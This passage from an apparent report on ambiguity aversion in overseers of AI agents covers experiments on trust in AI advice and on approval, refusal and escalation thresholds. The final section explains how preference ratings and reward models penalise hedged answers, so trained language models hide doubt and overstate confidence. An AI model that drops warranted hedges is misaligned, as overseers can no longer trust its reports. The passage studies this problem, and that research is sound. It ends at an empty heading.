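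The evidence for a link with ordinary ambiguity aversion comes from the first box, which many ambiguity-averse people treat as worse than an even chance. Among those who faced the uncertain second box, 16 of the 32 people who had treated the first box as an even chance updated in line with Bayes' rule on average, compared with 6 of the other 37. The gap was similar among people who faced the known second box, where the signal involved no ambiguity. So the link may reflect skill with probabilities as much as a shared dislike of the unknown.

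### Messages that may mean the opposite

An overseer may doubt what a message means as well as how accurate it is. For example, a new monitoring tool might mark a job with an amber flag without explaining the rule behind it. In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) studied this problem by asking 119 people to guess a number between 0 and 100 and paying them more for closer guesses. A computer showed one symbol if the number was below 50. If the number was above 50, it showed one of two other symbols, depending on whether the number was above or below a stated threshold. A ball drawn from a hidden urn determined which symbol had which meaning.

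If the urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, either symbol reveals only that the number is above 50, and the best guess is 75. If the mix is unknown and the threshold is 96, a maxmin person considers two extremes, that the symbol means "between 50 and 96" or that it means "between 96 and 100". The person guesses 83.9, because the expected miss is then about 14 in either case. This guess protects against not knowing what the symbol means, but it is further from the truth on average than a guess of 75.

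Kellner and colleagues focused on the 57 people who had handled simpler messages correctly, 32 of whom were averse to ambiguity in a separate test. When averse people faced the unknown urn, their guesses rose by about 1.3 points for every ten-point rise in the threshold, in addition to any effect of *anchoring*, the tendency to drift towards any number on display. The maxmin rule predicts a rise of 3.5 to 4.2 points. People who were neutral towards ambiguity showed no significant effect apart from anchoring.

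The direction of these results supports ambiguity aversion, but the comparisons are weak. Ambiguity-averse people who faced the known urn moved by about 1.0 point, close to the 1.3 points for the unknown urn, although the 1.0 was not significantly different from zero. For ambiguity-neutral people who faced the unknown urn, the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be several times as large. Among people who had struggled with the simpler messages, reactions to the threshold were only weakly related to attitudes to ambiguity.

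Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested a more extreme case, in which a message might be true or false. People could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. A computer then reported the colour, but a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the report was true or gave the opposite colour. After the message, the chance of winning, previously known to be one half, could be anything from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example of dilation. Under the maxmin rule with standard updating, ambiguity-averse people should value the bet less after any message and pay to avoid hearing one.

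Of the 35 ambiguity-averse people, 57% gave the bet exactly the same value after the message as before, and only 31% lowered it. Of the 17 people who liked ambiguity, 59% raised the bet's value. About 37% of averse people put a negative value on the message, as the theory predicts, but so did 43% of neutral people, who had no such reason to avoid it. The published version (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023) reports the same contrast between averse and ambiguity-seeking people.

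Ambiguity-averse people may have kept to the choice they would have planned before the message, or ignored a message that could only make them worse off. Either would be sensible here. An overseer loses nothing by ignoring an agent whose reports are as likely to be false as true, but loses useful advice by ignoring one that is right between 65% and 95% of the time. There is also some evidence that people dislike such messages. Kellner and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which people gave up a slightly better option to avoid depending on one.

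### Advice from AI systems

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the "data-generating process" behind a message), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested how people update on AI advice when they do not know how good it is. They showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave one of two recommendations, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. About half knew nothing about the assistant's accuracy. The others learned how the model had been trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over 21 and for people under 21.

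Participants in both groups changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a strong opinion, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong opinion. This differs from Bayes' rule. If the assistant were 80% accurate, someone who had put the chance of "over 21" at 50% should raise it by 30 percentage points after hearing "More likely Over 21", while someone who had put it at 5% should raise it by 12.

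One possible explanation is that people treat the advice as a statement to agree or disagree with. Someone who sees a 5% chance that a person is over 21, and is told that the person is more likely over 21, moves part of the way towards agreeing. Someone who starts at 70% already agrees, so they don't change their estimate. On average, participants stopped reacting to an "over" recommendation once their own estimate was above about 62%, although fewer than half of them individually showed a clear cut-off. An overseer who responded like this would learn nothing when an agent confirmed a moderately confident opinion, even when the confirmation should make them considerably more confident.

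Giving people the accuracy figures did not change this pattern, so ambiguity about accuracy does not seem to cause it. But Kovach and colleagues did not design the experiment to test theories in which people consider several probabilities at once, or to compare AI advice with advice from humans.

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports a laboratory study of how participants judged financial forecasts by human analysts and by machine learning systems. Participants were about equally ambiguity *seeking* towards both, and about equally insensitive to changes in how likely a forecast was to be accurate. They trusted the machines more because they expected the machines' forecasts to be more accurate.

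This is the most direct evidence on ambiguity attitudes towards AI predictions, and it does not support the idea that people avoid them because their accuracy is unknown. The insensitivity may matter more in practice, because more insensitive participants were less likely to turn their beliefs about accuracy into trust. Under the earlier formula for matching probabilities, someone with an insensitivity index of 0.4 who believed that a machine was right 80% of the time and an analyst 60% would respond as if the two had known accuracies only 12 points apart. Financially literate participants were more insensitive, so expertise would not necessarily help. Since participants were judging forecasts, not authorising an agent to act, they might have been more cautious if a wrong forecast could have destroyed something.

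Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, tested whether people's reliance on an AI system depends on why it is uncertain. In their experiment, 240 people used AI predictions of health insurance costs. Some predictions came with a message about randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and others with one about gaps in what the model had learned (epistemic uncertainty). Both messages made people rely less on the predictions than when they were shown no uncertainty, but the message about randomness had the stronger effect.

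Simple ambiguity aversion predicts the opposite result, because a gap in the model's knowledge is closer to Ellsberg's unknown urn. One explanation consistent with ambiguity aversion is that participants thought predictions were more likely to be wrong when the data were random, and this outweighed any dislike of vague odds. They might also have hoped to fill a gap in the model's knowledge with their own, which is impossible with randomness. The result suggests that an overseer will not automatically prefer an agent that attributes its uncertainty to chance over one that attributes it to missing knowledge.

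### A trial that keeps the expected accuracy fixed

In August 2026, Nguyen registered *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, a trial that makes an AI system's accuracy vaguer without changing the best estimate of it. The trial plans to recruit 300 people in Vietnam, who will estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see the AI system's estimate of each, and then give a final answer. They will earn more money for more accurate final answers. The trial will measure the weight they put on advice, which is how far they move from their first estimate toward the AI system's.

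Participants differ only in what they read about the system beforehand:

| Group | Statement about accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 people | none |
| 125 people | accurate in 80 of 100 test cases |
| 125 people | accurate in 65 to 95 of 100 cases, with no more precise figure available |

A prediction counts as accurate if it is within 15% of the true value. The AI's estimates for the three meals are the same for everyone.

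Nguyen bases the trial's main prediction on alpha-maxmin, in which a person who puts a weight of α on the worst case treats the range as an accuracy of 95 − 30α per cent. That is 89% at α = 0.2, 80% at α = 0.5 and 71% at α = 0.8. The range should therefore make ambiguity-averse people rely less on the AI and ambiguity-seeking people rely more. If the sample contained equal numbers of both, the average weight on advice could be the same in the two large groups even if the range affected nearly everyone. So the main test is whether the effect of the range depends on each person's attitude to ambiguity, which the trial measures first with real urns and later with different questions.

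Participants also give their best guess of how many of 100 similar tasks the system would answer correctly, along with the lowest and highest numbers they would expect. The best guesses will show whether the stated range also lowered the accuracy they expected. As a further check, participants say how clear the statement was and how certain they feel about the system's accuracy. The stated range should reduce certainty but not clarity. If it reduces clarity too, it may just have confused people.

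Participants may not treat even "80 of 100" as a known accuracy. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not fully confident about how their signals were generated. If participants also doubt the single figure, the difference between the two groups will shrink. The prediction also assumes that attitudes to urns carry over to an AI's accuracy. The lack of correlation in Liang's results makes this doubtful.

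The trial is also fairly small for its purpose. Nguyen expects the range to lower the weight people give the advice by roughly 0.15 among the most ambiguity-averse people and raise it by about as much among the most ambiguity-seeking. The design has an 85% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but only a 62% chance if errors in measuring people's attitudes make the effect look about a quarter smaller. Nguyen says in advance that a non-significant result would not rule out an effect. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026, and its registry entry gives no results.

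### Other reasons to accept or refuse an algorithm

People can also favour one source of uncertainty over another when the odds are identical. In Farjam (2019), *On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?*, participants' results could depend either on choices other people had made or on states a computer generated. Those people had not known their choices would affect anyone else, so spite and strategy played no part. Participants preferred to depend on the computer, even when the distribution of outcomes was the same. This preference would work in an AI system's favour, so it could hide an aversion to the AI's unknown accuracy in a comparison between AI and human advice. That is a good reason to compare known and unknown accuracy within one source, as Nguyen does.

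People could reject algorithms for a reason other than ambiguity aversion, even when they know exactly how accurate the algorithms are. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that each extra unit of forecasting error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose a person's displeasure equals the square root of the error, an algorithm always misses by 4 units, and a human expert is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 units otherwise. The expert's average error is larger, at 4.5 units, but the person's average displeasure is 1.5 with the expert and 2 with the algorithm, so the person would choose the expert for the chance of a perfect answer.

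Participants were therefore less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were hard to predict, and, other things being equal, they preferred methods whose performance varied more. This could explain why randomness in the data reduced reliance so much in the insurance experiment. If costs are partly random, no model can be nearly perfect, and a person might prefer to gamble on their own judgement. But a model that lacks some knowledge could still be exactly right in a given case.

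What people have seen an AI system do also affects how accurate they expect it to be, and so how much they rely on it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and asked after each whether they would count on the next result being a success. The researchers attributed the sequences to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it came from a human, less when they thought it came from an AI, and least when they thought it came from dice. So overseers who are shown an AI agent's good record may be less persuaded by it than by the same record from a human colleague.

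The kind of error also affects how reliable people expect an AI system to be. In an experiment reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, would solve school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail on an easy problem than after seeing it fail on a hard one.

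Dreyfuss and Raux found the same tendency among parents and expectant parents, whom they showed mistaken answers from a real parenting chatbot. All the answers were useless, but one group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, while the other saw stranger ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. The strange errors had lowered people's estimates of how well the chatbot performed. An observer who saw only which links people chose might have thought they avoided the chatbot because they disliked the unknown.

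Expectations of this kind can also lead people to rely too much on an AI system. In another of their experiments, people were right on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 choices and saw the result of each. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of them ended up giving it both kinds of problem, apparently because they saw it succeed on hard problems and concluded that it must be good at easy ones. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15% did so, and 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55% for the humanlike AI.

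## From a vague risk estimate to approval, refusal or escalation

Knowing how likely a plan is to fail does not settle whether to approve it, because the acceptable risk depends on what the plan is worth. Suppose the overseer can approve plan B or leave the records in the old database. Moving them saves the company $10,000, and losing them would cost it $100,000. If refusing costs nothing, the overseer should approve when

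benefit > probability of harm × size of harm

Dividing both sides by the size of the harm gives a threshold. Here it is 10,000/100,000, so the overseer should approve any plan with less than a 10% chance of data loss.

At its midpoint of 8%, plan B is worth $2,000 on average, so it passes. A maxmin overseer uses 14% in the same formula, values the plan at −$4,000 and refuses it. At the midpoint, plan B is worth approving if the move saves more than $8,000, but a maxmin overseer needs it to save more than $14,000. Between those figures, the overseer refuses a plan that is worth approving on the best estimate. The $6,000 gap is half the width of the range times the harm, so a maxmin overseer gives up the most when the range is wide and the harm is large.

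### When doing nothing is the vague option

Refusal is a safe default only if the overseer knows what will happen after refusing. Suppose an AI security agent reports a 5% to 25% chance that an attacker has entered a server. An attack would cost the company $100,000 if it left the server running, and shutting the server down would cost $20,000 in lost business. On another day, the agent finds a fault that will certainly cost $20,000 if nobody fixes it. It proposes a patch with a 5% to 25% chance of causing $100,000 of damage.

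| | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of doing nothing | Best at the midpoint | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible attack | $20,000 | $5,000 to $25,000 | do nothing | shut down |
| Risky patch | $5,000 to $25,000 | $20,000 | apply patch | do nothing |

In both cases, the maxmin overseer pays $5,000 more on average to avoid the vague option. The overseer approves a drastic action in response to the possible attack and refuses a useful patch.

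Doctors face the same two situations. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, showed that ambiguity aversion makes a doctor more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, but less inclined when the treatment's effects are ambiguous. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, explain why. Treatment narrows the gap between outcomes for sick and healthy patients, so the result depends less on an unknown chance of disease. If the doctor knows the disease but not the chance that treatment will fail, leaving the patient untreated avoids that unknown.

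Often the risks of both options are vague. Leaving aside the $10,000 saving, suppose the old database has a 6% to 12% chance of losing the data this year. Plan B is better at the midpoints, 8% against 9%, but a maxmin overseer compares the worst cases, 14% and 12%, and refuses it. If the old database's range were 0% to 15%, its midpoint would be 7.5%, and leaving the data there would be slightly better. But the maxmin overseer would approve the move, because Plan B's worst case of 14% is lower than 15%.

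An agent that gives a risk range for its own plan and says nothing about the old database may therefore make refusal look like the option with known odds when it isn't. This is an inference from economic theory, since neither medical paper observed doctors' choices or involved AI. Sevim and Felder also doubt whether their results would hold for people who avoid vague odds in some cases and seek them in others, as in the fourfold pattern.

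### Where escalation fits

An overseer who can ask a specialist has three choices, much like a doctor who can order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer described the doctor's choice using two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the higher one, and tests first between them.

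For an AI agent's plan the order is reversed, because a higher probability of harm favours refusal. Suppose a specialist's review costs $500, catches 80% of the plans that would lose data and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. With the same saving and harm as before, and *p* for the chance of data loss, the three choices are worth:

- approve: 10,000 − 100,000*p*
- escalate, then follow the specialist: 8,500 − 27,000*p*
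- refuse: 0

Approval is best when *p* is below about 2%, refusal is best above about 31%, and escalation is best in between. A maxmin overseer applies the same thresholds to the top of the range:

| Reported chance of data loss | Overseer who uses the midpoint | Maxmin overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 3% | approves | escalates |
| 2% to 14% | escalates | escalates |
| 25% to 35% | escalates | refuses |

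The maxmin overseer escalates a plan that the other would approve, and refuses one that the other would escalate. Sevim and Felder proved a general version of this result using the smooth model. Ambiguity aversion moves both thresholds towards doing nothing when the risk of treatment is vague, and towards treatment when the diagnosis is vague. The band of probabilities in which people test may widen or narrow. A company therefore can't tell how ambiguity-averse its overseers are by counting how often they escalate.

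Some people may also dislike not knowing what a test will show. Sevim and Felder found that this aversion reduces testing, both when the diagnosis is ambiguous and when the treatment is. The aversion resembles that of the overseer who would pay not to hear a diagnosis, and it would lead people to approve or refuse without asking anyone.

### What avoiding plan B costs

In the original choice between plans A and B, an ambiguity-averse overseer who always takes plan A should expect 100 losses over 1,000 choices. Always taking plan B would lead to 80, if its average risk is 8%. The 20 extra losses would cost $2 million at $100,000 each. If only a quarter of overseers avoided plan B, roughly the share who were clearly averse in the Dutch panel, the company should expect 5 extra losses instead of 20.

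This calculation depends on the 8% estimate being roughly right. If plan B's true average were above 10%, the overseers who avoided it would be saving the company money. Correcting a wrong estimate would take many runs. In 100 runs, a true rate of 8% would typically produce between 5 and 11 losses, and a rate of 10% between 7 and 13, so one batch of results could easily fit either rate.

The way an agent chooses its proposals can also make the midpoint too low. Suppose it drafts twenty plans and proposes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It is more likely to pick a plan whose risk it has underestimated, so the chosen plan's estimate will tend to be too low even if the twenty estimates are right on average. This bias is larger when the estimates are rough. An overseer who raises the chosen plan's risk estimate to correct for it is not showing ambiguity aversion.

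Even when the average risk estimate is right, errors shared across jobs can make the total number of losses less predictable. If each of the 1,000 jobs had a separate risk, averaging 8%, plan B would almost always lead to between 55 and 105 losses, and would have fewer losses than plan A about 94% of the time. But if all the jobs shared one unknown rate, equally likely to be 2% or 14%, plan A would have fewer losses half the time. A company that could survive 100 losses but not 140 would then have good reason to choose plan A.

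Irreversible harm is another reason to hold back. In the choice between plan B and leaving the records alone, suppose a $1,000 trial would reveal whether the chance of loss is 2% or 14%. Approving now is worth $2,000 on average. Running the trial and approving only if the chance is 2% is worth half of $8,000, minus the $1,000 fee, or $3,000. If the chance were known to be 8%, a trial would reveal nothing useful and the overseer should approve at once. So an overseer who follows expected utility may delay a vague plan while approving a precise one with the same midpoint. This reason for delay disappears if no trial can narrow the range, or if the company can cheaply reverse the move.

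People who decide for others may have less freedom to act on a dislike of vague odds. Sevim and Felder cite Marc Fleurbaey's argument that public regulators should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions. They would let a doctor respect an ambiguity-averse patient's wishes when the decision affects only the two of them, but not when a shared insurance fund pays for the result. An overseer who approves actions for a company or its customers is usually closer to the regulator's position.

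### What prescribers say they want

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs what they would want from an AI agent that could prescribe without a clinician reviewing each decision. Three quarters were physicians, and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system.

The survey described an agent that passed a case to the clinician because its confidence was low. In one version, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them, which is close to aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, the agent's training data contained few patients like this one, which is epistemic uncertainty. The clinicians then chose what the screen should show.

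| Preferred display | Evidence favours no drug | Few similar patients in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The share of people who wanted the system to make no recommendation tripled when the agent lacked knowledge. Ambiguity aversion predicts this increase. The insurance experiment found the opposite pattern, with people relying less on predictions after a message about randomness than after one about gaps in the model's knowledge.

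But the clinicians had other reasons to answer as they did. Confidence values from an agent that has seen few similar patients may be wrong, and a clinician might not want to be influenced by them. A clinician told that several drugs are defensible would also naturally ask for a list of them. The survey did not keep the chance of harm the same in both versions, and the question was about what to display after escalation, when the agent had already handed over the decision.

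Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism that stops the agent and calls a clinician when its confidence is too low. This does not mean they would permit prescribing with such a mechanism. Without a clinician's sign-off, at most 5% supported new prescriptions by an agent, and support was only 23.5% even for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

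The clinicians also cared whether the agent's confidence was accurate. They rated safety on a five-point scale, where 3 meant as safe as an agent that never escalates. An agent with calibrated escalation scored 3.71, and one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06. They apparently thought poorly calibrated escalation was worse than none, perhaps because it would give false reassurance about the cases that were not escalated. They did not agree on who should set the threshold, but only 5.3% chose the AI company.

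LaRocco and colleagues then described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. In two, the agent had neither stated its confidence nor escalated. In the other two it had done both, and the clinician had agreed with it. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In all four cases, the average rating was higher for the institutions (the AI company, the regulator and the hospital) than for the individuals (the clinician and the patient), although very low ratings for the patient pulled down the individuals' average.

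When the clinician had reviewed the case, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the agent had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. LaRocco and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can make a real judgement about a doubt the system has disclosed. An overseer could also take it as a warning that approving a plan after a stated doubt brings slightly more blame. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison that the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

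These are all stated preferences. No respondent had a patient waiting or faced a lawsuit, and a busy clinician might accept a recommendation once it is on the screen, even after saying they did not want to see it.

### Blame and having to explain

An overseer who doesn't personally mind vague odds could still avoid them for fear of blame. If plan A fails, the overseer can point to the known 10% risk and call it bad luck. If plan B fails, someone may ask why the overseer approved a plan whose risk nobody could estimate precisely.

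*Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986) tested several explanations for ambiguity aversion. According to *Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008), Curley and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion increased when more people watched the decision, and that this had a stronger effect than the other factors they varied.

Trautmann and colleagues offered 41 students an imaginary choice between a known 50% chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. They asked 19 of them to write down their names and email addresses first, because someone from the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. In that group, 79% chose the known chance, compared with 50% of the other 22 students.

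In their main experiment, they tried to remove any possibility of blame. Each of 140 students could win one of two films on DVD, and chose between a card with a known even chance and one with unknown odds. Some first told the experimenter which film they wanted, while others kept it to themselves, so nobody else could know whether they had won or lost.

| | Chose known odds when preference was public | Chose known odds when preference was private |
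|---|---|---|
| Both cards cost the same | 65% | 33% |
| Unknown card cost €0.50 less | 43% | 17% |

Keeping students' film preferences private eliminated ambiguity aversion. Trautmann and colleagues attribute this to the absence of judgement by others, but a private preference also makes it easier to avoid disappointment. Among students with private preferences who took the unknown card and later named a favourite, 26 of 40 said they had won the film they preferred, more than expected by chance. Some may have decided afterwards that they had wanted the film they got, whereas an overseer could not decide that they had wanted to lose a company's data.

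The evidence that having to justify a choice reduces ambiguity aversion is poor. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, describe accountability as a proven remedy and recommend that analysts justify their judgements of a machine learning model's rules. The study they cite, *The effect of accountability on loss aversion* (Vieider, 2009), found that accountability reduced *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012) found the same when people had to justify risky choices that also affected someone else, but neither result is about vague probabilities.

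In an earlier paper, *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability* (2008), Vieider argued that accountability helps when more thought leads to a clearly correct answer, and otherwise pushes people towards whatever is easiest to defend. He named ambiguity aversion as a case where accountability makes decisions worse. In his experiment, people who expected an interview about their choices were less likely to reverse them when the same gamble appeared as a gain and then as a loss. A careful person can notice and correct such inconsistencies.

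Having to justify their judgements made people less confident but no more accurate in the two experiments reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. An overseer who must explain every approval might therefore become less sure of plan B without learning anything new about it. The effect could be stronger if the company asks for explanations only after approvals that go wrong, because refusals rarely lead to visible failures.

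### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Ambiguity aversion would lead to too much refusal, but access to AI advice can have the opposite effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the study's AI model nearly always got wrong.

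In some experiments, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions they declined in three of the comparisons.

| How people received AI advice | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment for accuracy | 36% | 6% |
| On request, with payments and penalties | 41% | 8% |
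| Automatically, with payments and penalties | 39% | 7% |

Under these payments, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the comparison where people had to request advice, those without AI got 27% of the questions right and, on these averages, lost about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and lost about 36 cents. One experiment also asked about confidence. When there were no payments, it averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

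Payments made people somewhat more careful. They requested advice less often, and in two of the three experiments with payments, people with access to AI declined more questions than they did without payments. But they still declined far fewer than people who had no AI.

Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was, so a strong aversion to sources of unknown accuracy should have made them wary of it. Most were not, perhaps because a direct answer gave them no reason to think about its accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether a range or a hedge would have led participants to say "I don't know" more often. Their study also doesn't show whether people would decline as rarely when the AI was usually right, in which case following it would often be sensible.

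Declining a film question is also easier than refusing an AI agent's plan, because refusing may delay a project or annoy a colleague. Still, in the experiment with automatic advice, few people set aside the answer on the screen and admitted that they did not know. This gives some support to the prescribers who wanted to see only the patient's data when the agent lacked knowledge.

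## How ratings and graders teach models to hide doubt

Overseers can respond only to the doubts a system reports, and training partly determines which ones it reports. Developers train language models on people's choices between answers and score them on tests that mark each answer right or wrong. Either practice can teach a model to leave out its doubts. Ambiguity aversion among raters could contribute, but a model could learn the same habit from raters who don't mind vague odds.

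### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a rater compares two answers about moving a database. They give the same advice for the same reasons, except that one begins "I'm not sure, but". Developers usually describe such choices with the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which gives each answer a score and converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the hedged answer scores *h* and the direct answer scores *d*,

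P(hedged answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(*d* − *h*))

These scores are measured in *logits*. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If two answers are equally good but hedging lowers one answer's score by one logit, the hedged answer wins 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%, of comparisons.

The penalty then passes through two rounds of training:

1. If hedged answers win 27% of otherwise equal comparisons, the reward model learns to score them one logit lower.
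2. When developers train the language model on these scores, they usually also charge it for drifting away from its original behaviour, at a rate β. At the best balance between the score and this charge, training multiplies the odds of a hedged answer against a direct one by exp(−penalty/β).

For a model that originally hedged half of its answers, this gives the following shares of hedged answers after training:

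| β | Hedge costs 0.1 logits | Hedge costs 1 logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.005% |

With β at 1, the trained model hedges as often as raters choose hedged answers. With a smaller β, training exaggerates the raters' preference. A dislike of hedges too slight to notice in the ratings can then remove almost half of the hedges, and a moderate dislike can remove nearly all. Real training often stops before the model reaches the hedging rates in the table, so they show the direction of training rather than what any particular model does.

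A penalty on hedges would do little harm if it depended on whether the answer was right. Suppose raters can check the facts, and a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by one logit but raises the score of a wrong answer by one logit. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging changes its expected score by −*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 2*p*. The model therefore does best to hedge when its answer is more likely wrong than right, which is useful to an overseer. If raters cannot check the facts and lower the score of every hedged answer by one logit, the model does best never to hedge, whatever *p* is.

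### Raters' mild penalty and reward models' strong one

*Relying on the Unreliable*, by Kaitlyn Zhou and co-authors, measured how far readers rely on hedged answers and also looked for the origin of models' confident tone. It searched four collections of compared texts, one of them synthetic, for phrases that weaken a claim ("I think") or strengthen it ("I'm certain"). Raters penalised doubt but did not reward displays of certainty. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

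Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these rates mean that a text with a weakening phrase lost about 53% of the time, a small penalty of about 0.12 logits. Even that may overstate the raters' dislike of hedges. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and indicate their certainty, answers with a strengthening phrase were right 53% of the time, while answers with a weakening phrase were right 32% of the time. If the texts in the four collections followed the same pattern, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected hedged texts more often.

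A reward model trained on these collections penalised doubt far more heavily. The researchers took questions such as "What is the capital of X?" and used the model to score replies that contained only an opening phrase, like "I think it's". The replies named no capital, so accuracy could not affect the scores.

| Opening phrase | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | 0.82 |
| Weakened | −1.86 |

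If these scores are logits, a weakened opening would beat a plain one about 0.3% of the time. The raters judged whole texts, in which a hedge is a small part, while the reward model scored only a few words, nearly all of them the hedge, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward model multiplied the raters' bias by fifty.

Models trained on human feedback did sound more certain. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example answers used more phrases that weaken a claim than phrases that strengthen one, while the version trained with human feedback did the reverse. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal. The versions also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the reward model's role.

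In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) gave reward models the same answer with either a high or a low confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 10. Every reward model they tested was biased towards the high score, though to different degrees. They also found that language models trained with human feedback consistently overstated their confidence on five sets of questions covering counting, mathematics, science, professional knowledge and common misconceptions.

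Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that then led a public ranking. For each question, they took a right and a wrong answer and wrote each in two ways, as "The answer is…" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argued that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four versions in this order:

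1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

In this order, the value of a hedge depends on whether the answer is right, as in the example with raters who can check the facts. The reward models' scores mostly did not follow this order. The table gives simple averages over four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Hedged right answer beat direct wrong one | Fall in accuracy due to the hedge | Hedged wrong answer beat direct wrong one |
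|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% | 9 points | 34% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 28% | 31 points | 5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 53% | 23 points | 13% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 52% | 23 points | 26% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 46% | 27 points | 5% |

Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Three of the five models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged right one more than half the time. One of these, the top-ranked Skywork Llama 8B, scored the hedged right answer higher on only 27% of the mathematics questions. The oldest model, DeBERTa, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy was close to chance even without the hedge.

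The last column matters most for an overseer, because a hedge on a wrong answer is a useful warning. The reward models nearly always gave the same wrong answer a higher score without the hedge. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the hedged version scored higher 63% of the time. The penalty also depended little on whether a reward model ranked the answers correctly. When Skywork Llama 8B ranked the direct answers correctly, it scored the right answer higher without the hedge on 93% to 100% of questions, depending on the set. When it ranked them wrongly, the figure was 87% to 100%.

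Fein and colleagues then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. An ideal reward model would score the high label highest only on questions where it could pick out the right answer. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's ability to pick out the right answer ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork Llama 8B, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So some reward models contain usable information about when confidence is justified, although their preference for confident wording hides much of it.

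The experiment covered questions with definite answers, and Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on these scores. The figures show what such training would reward. How closely a trained model would match the rewarded behavior also depends on its behavior before training and on β.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

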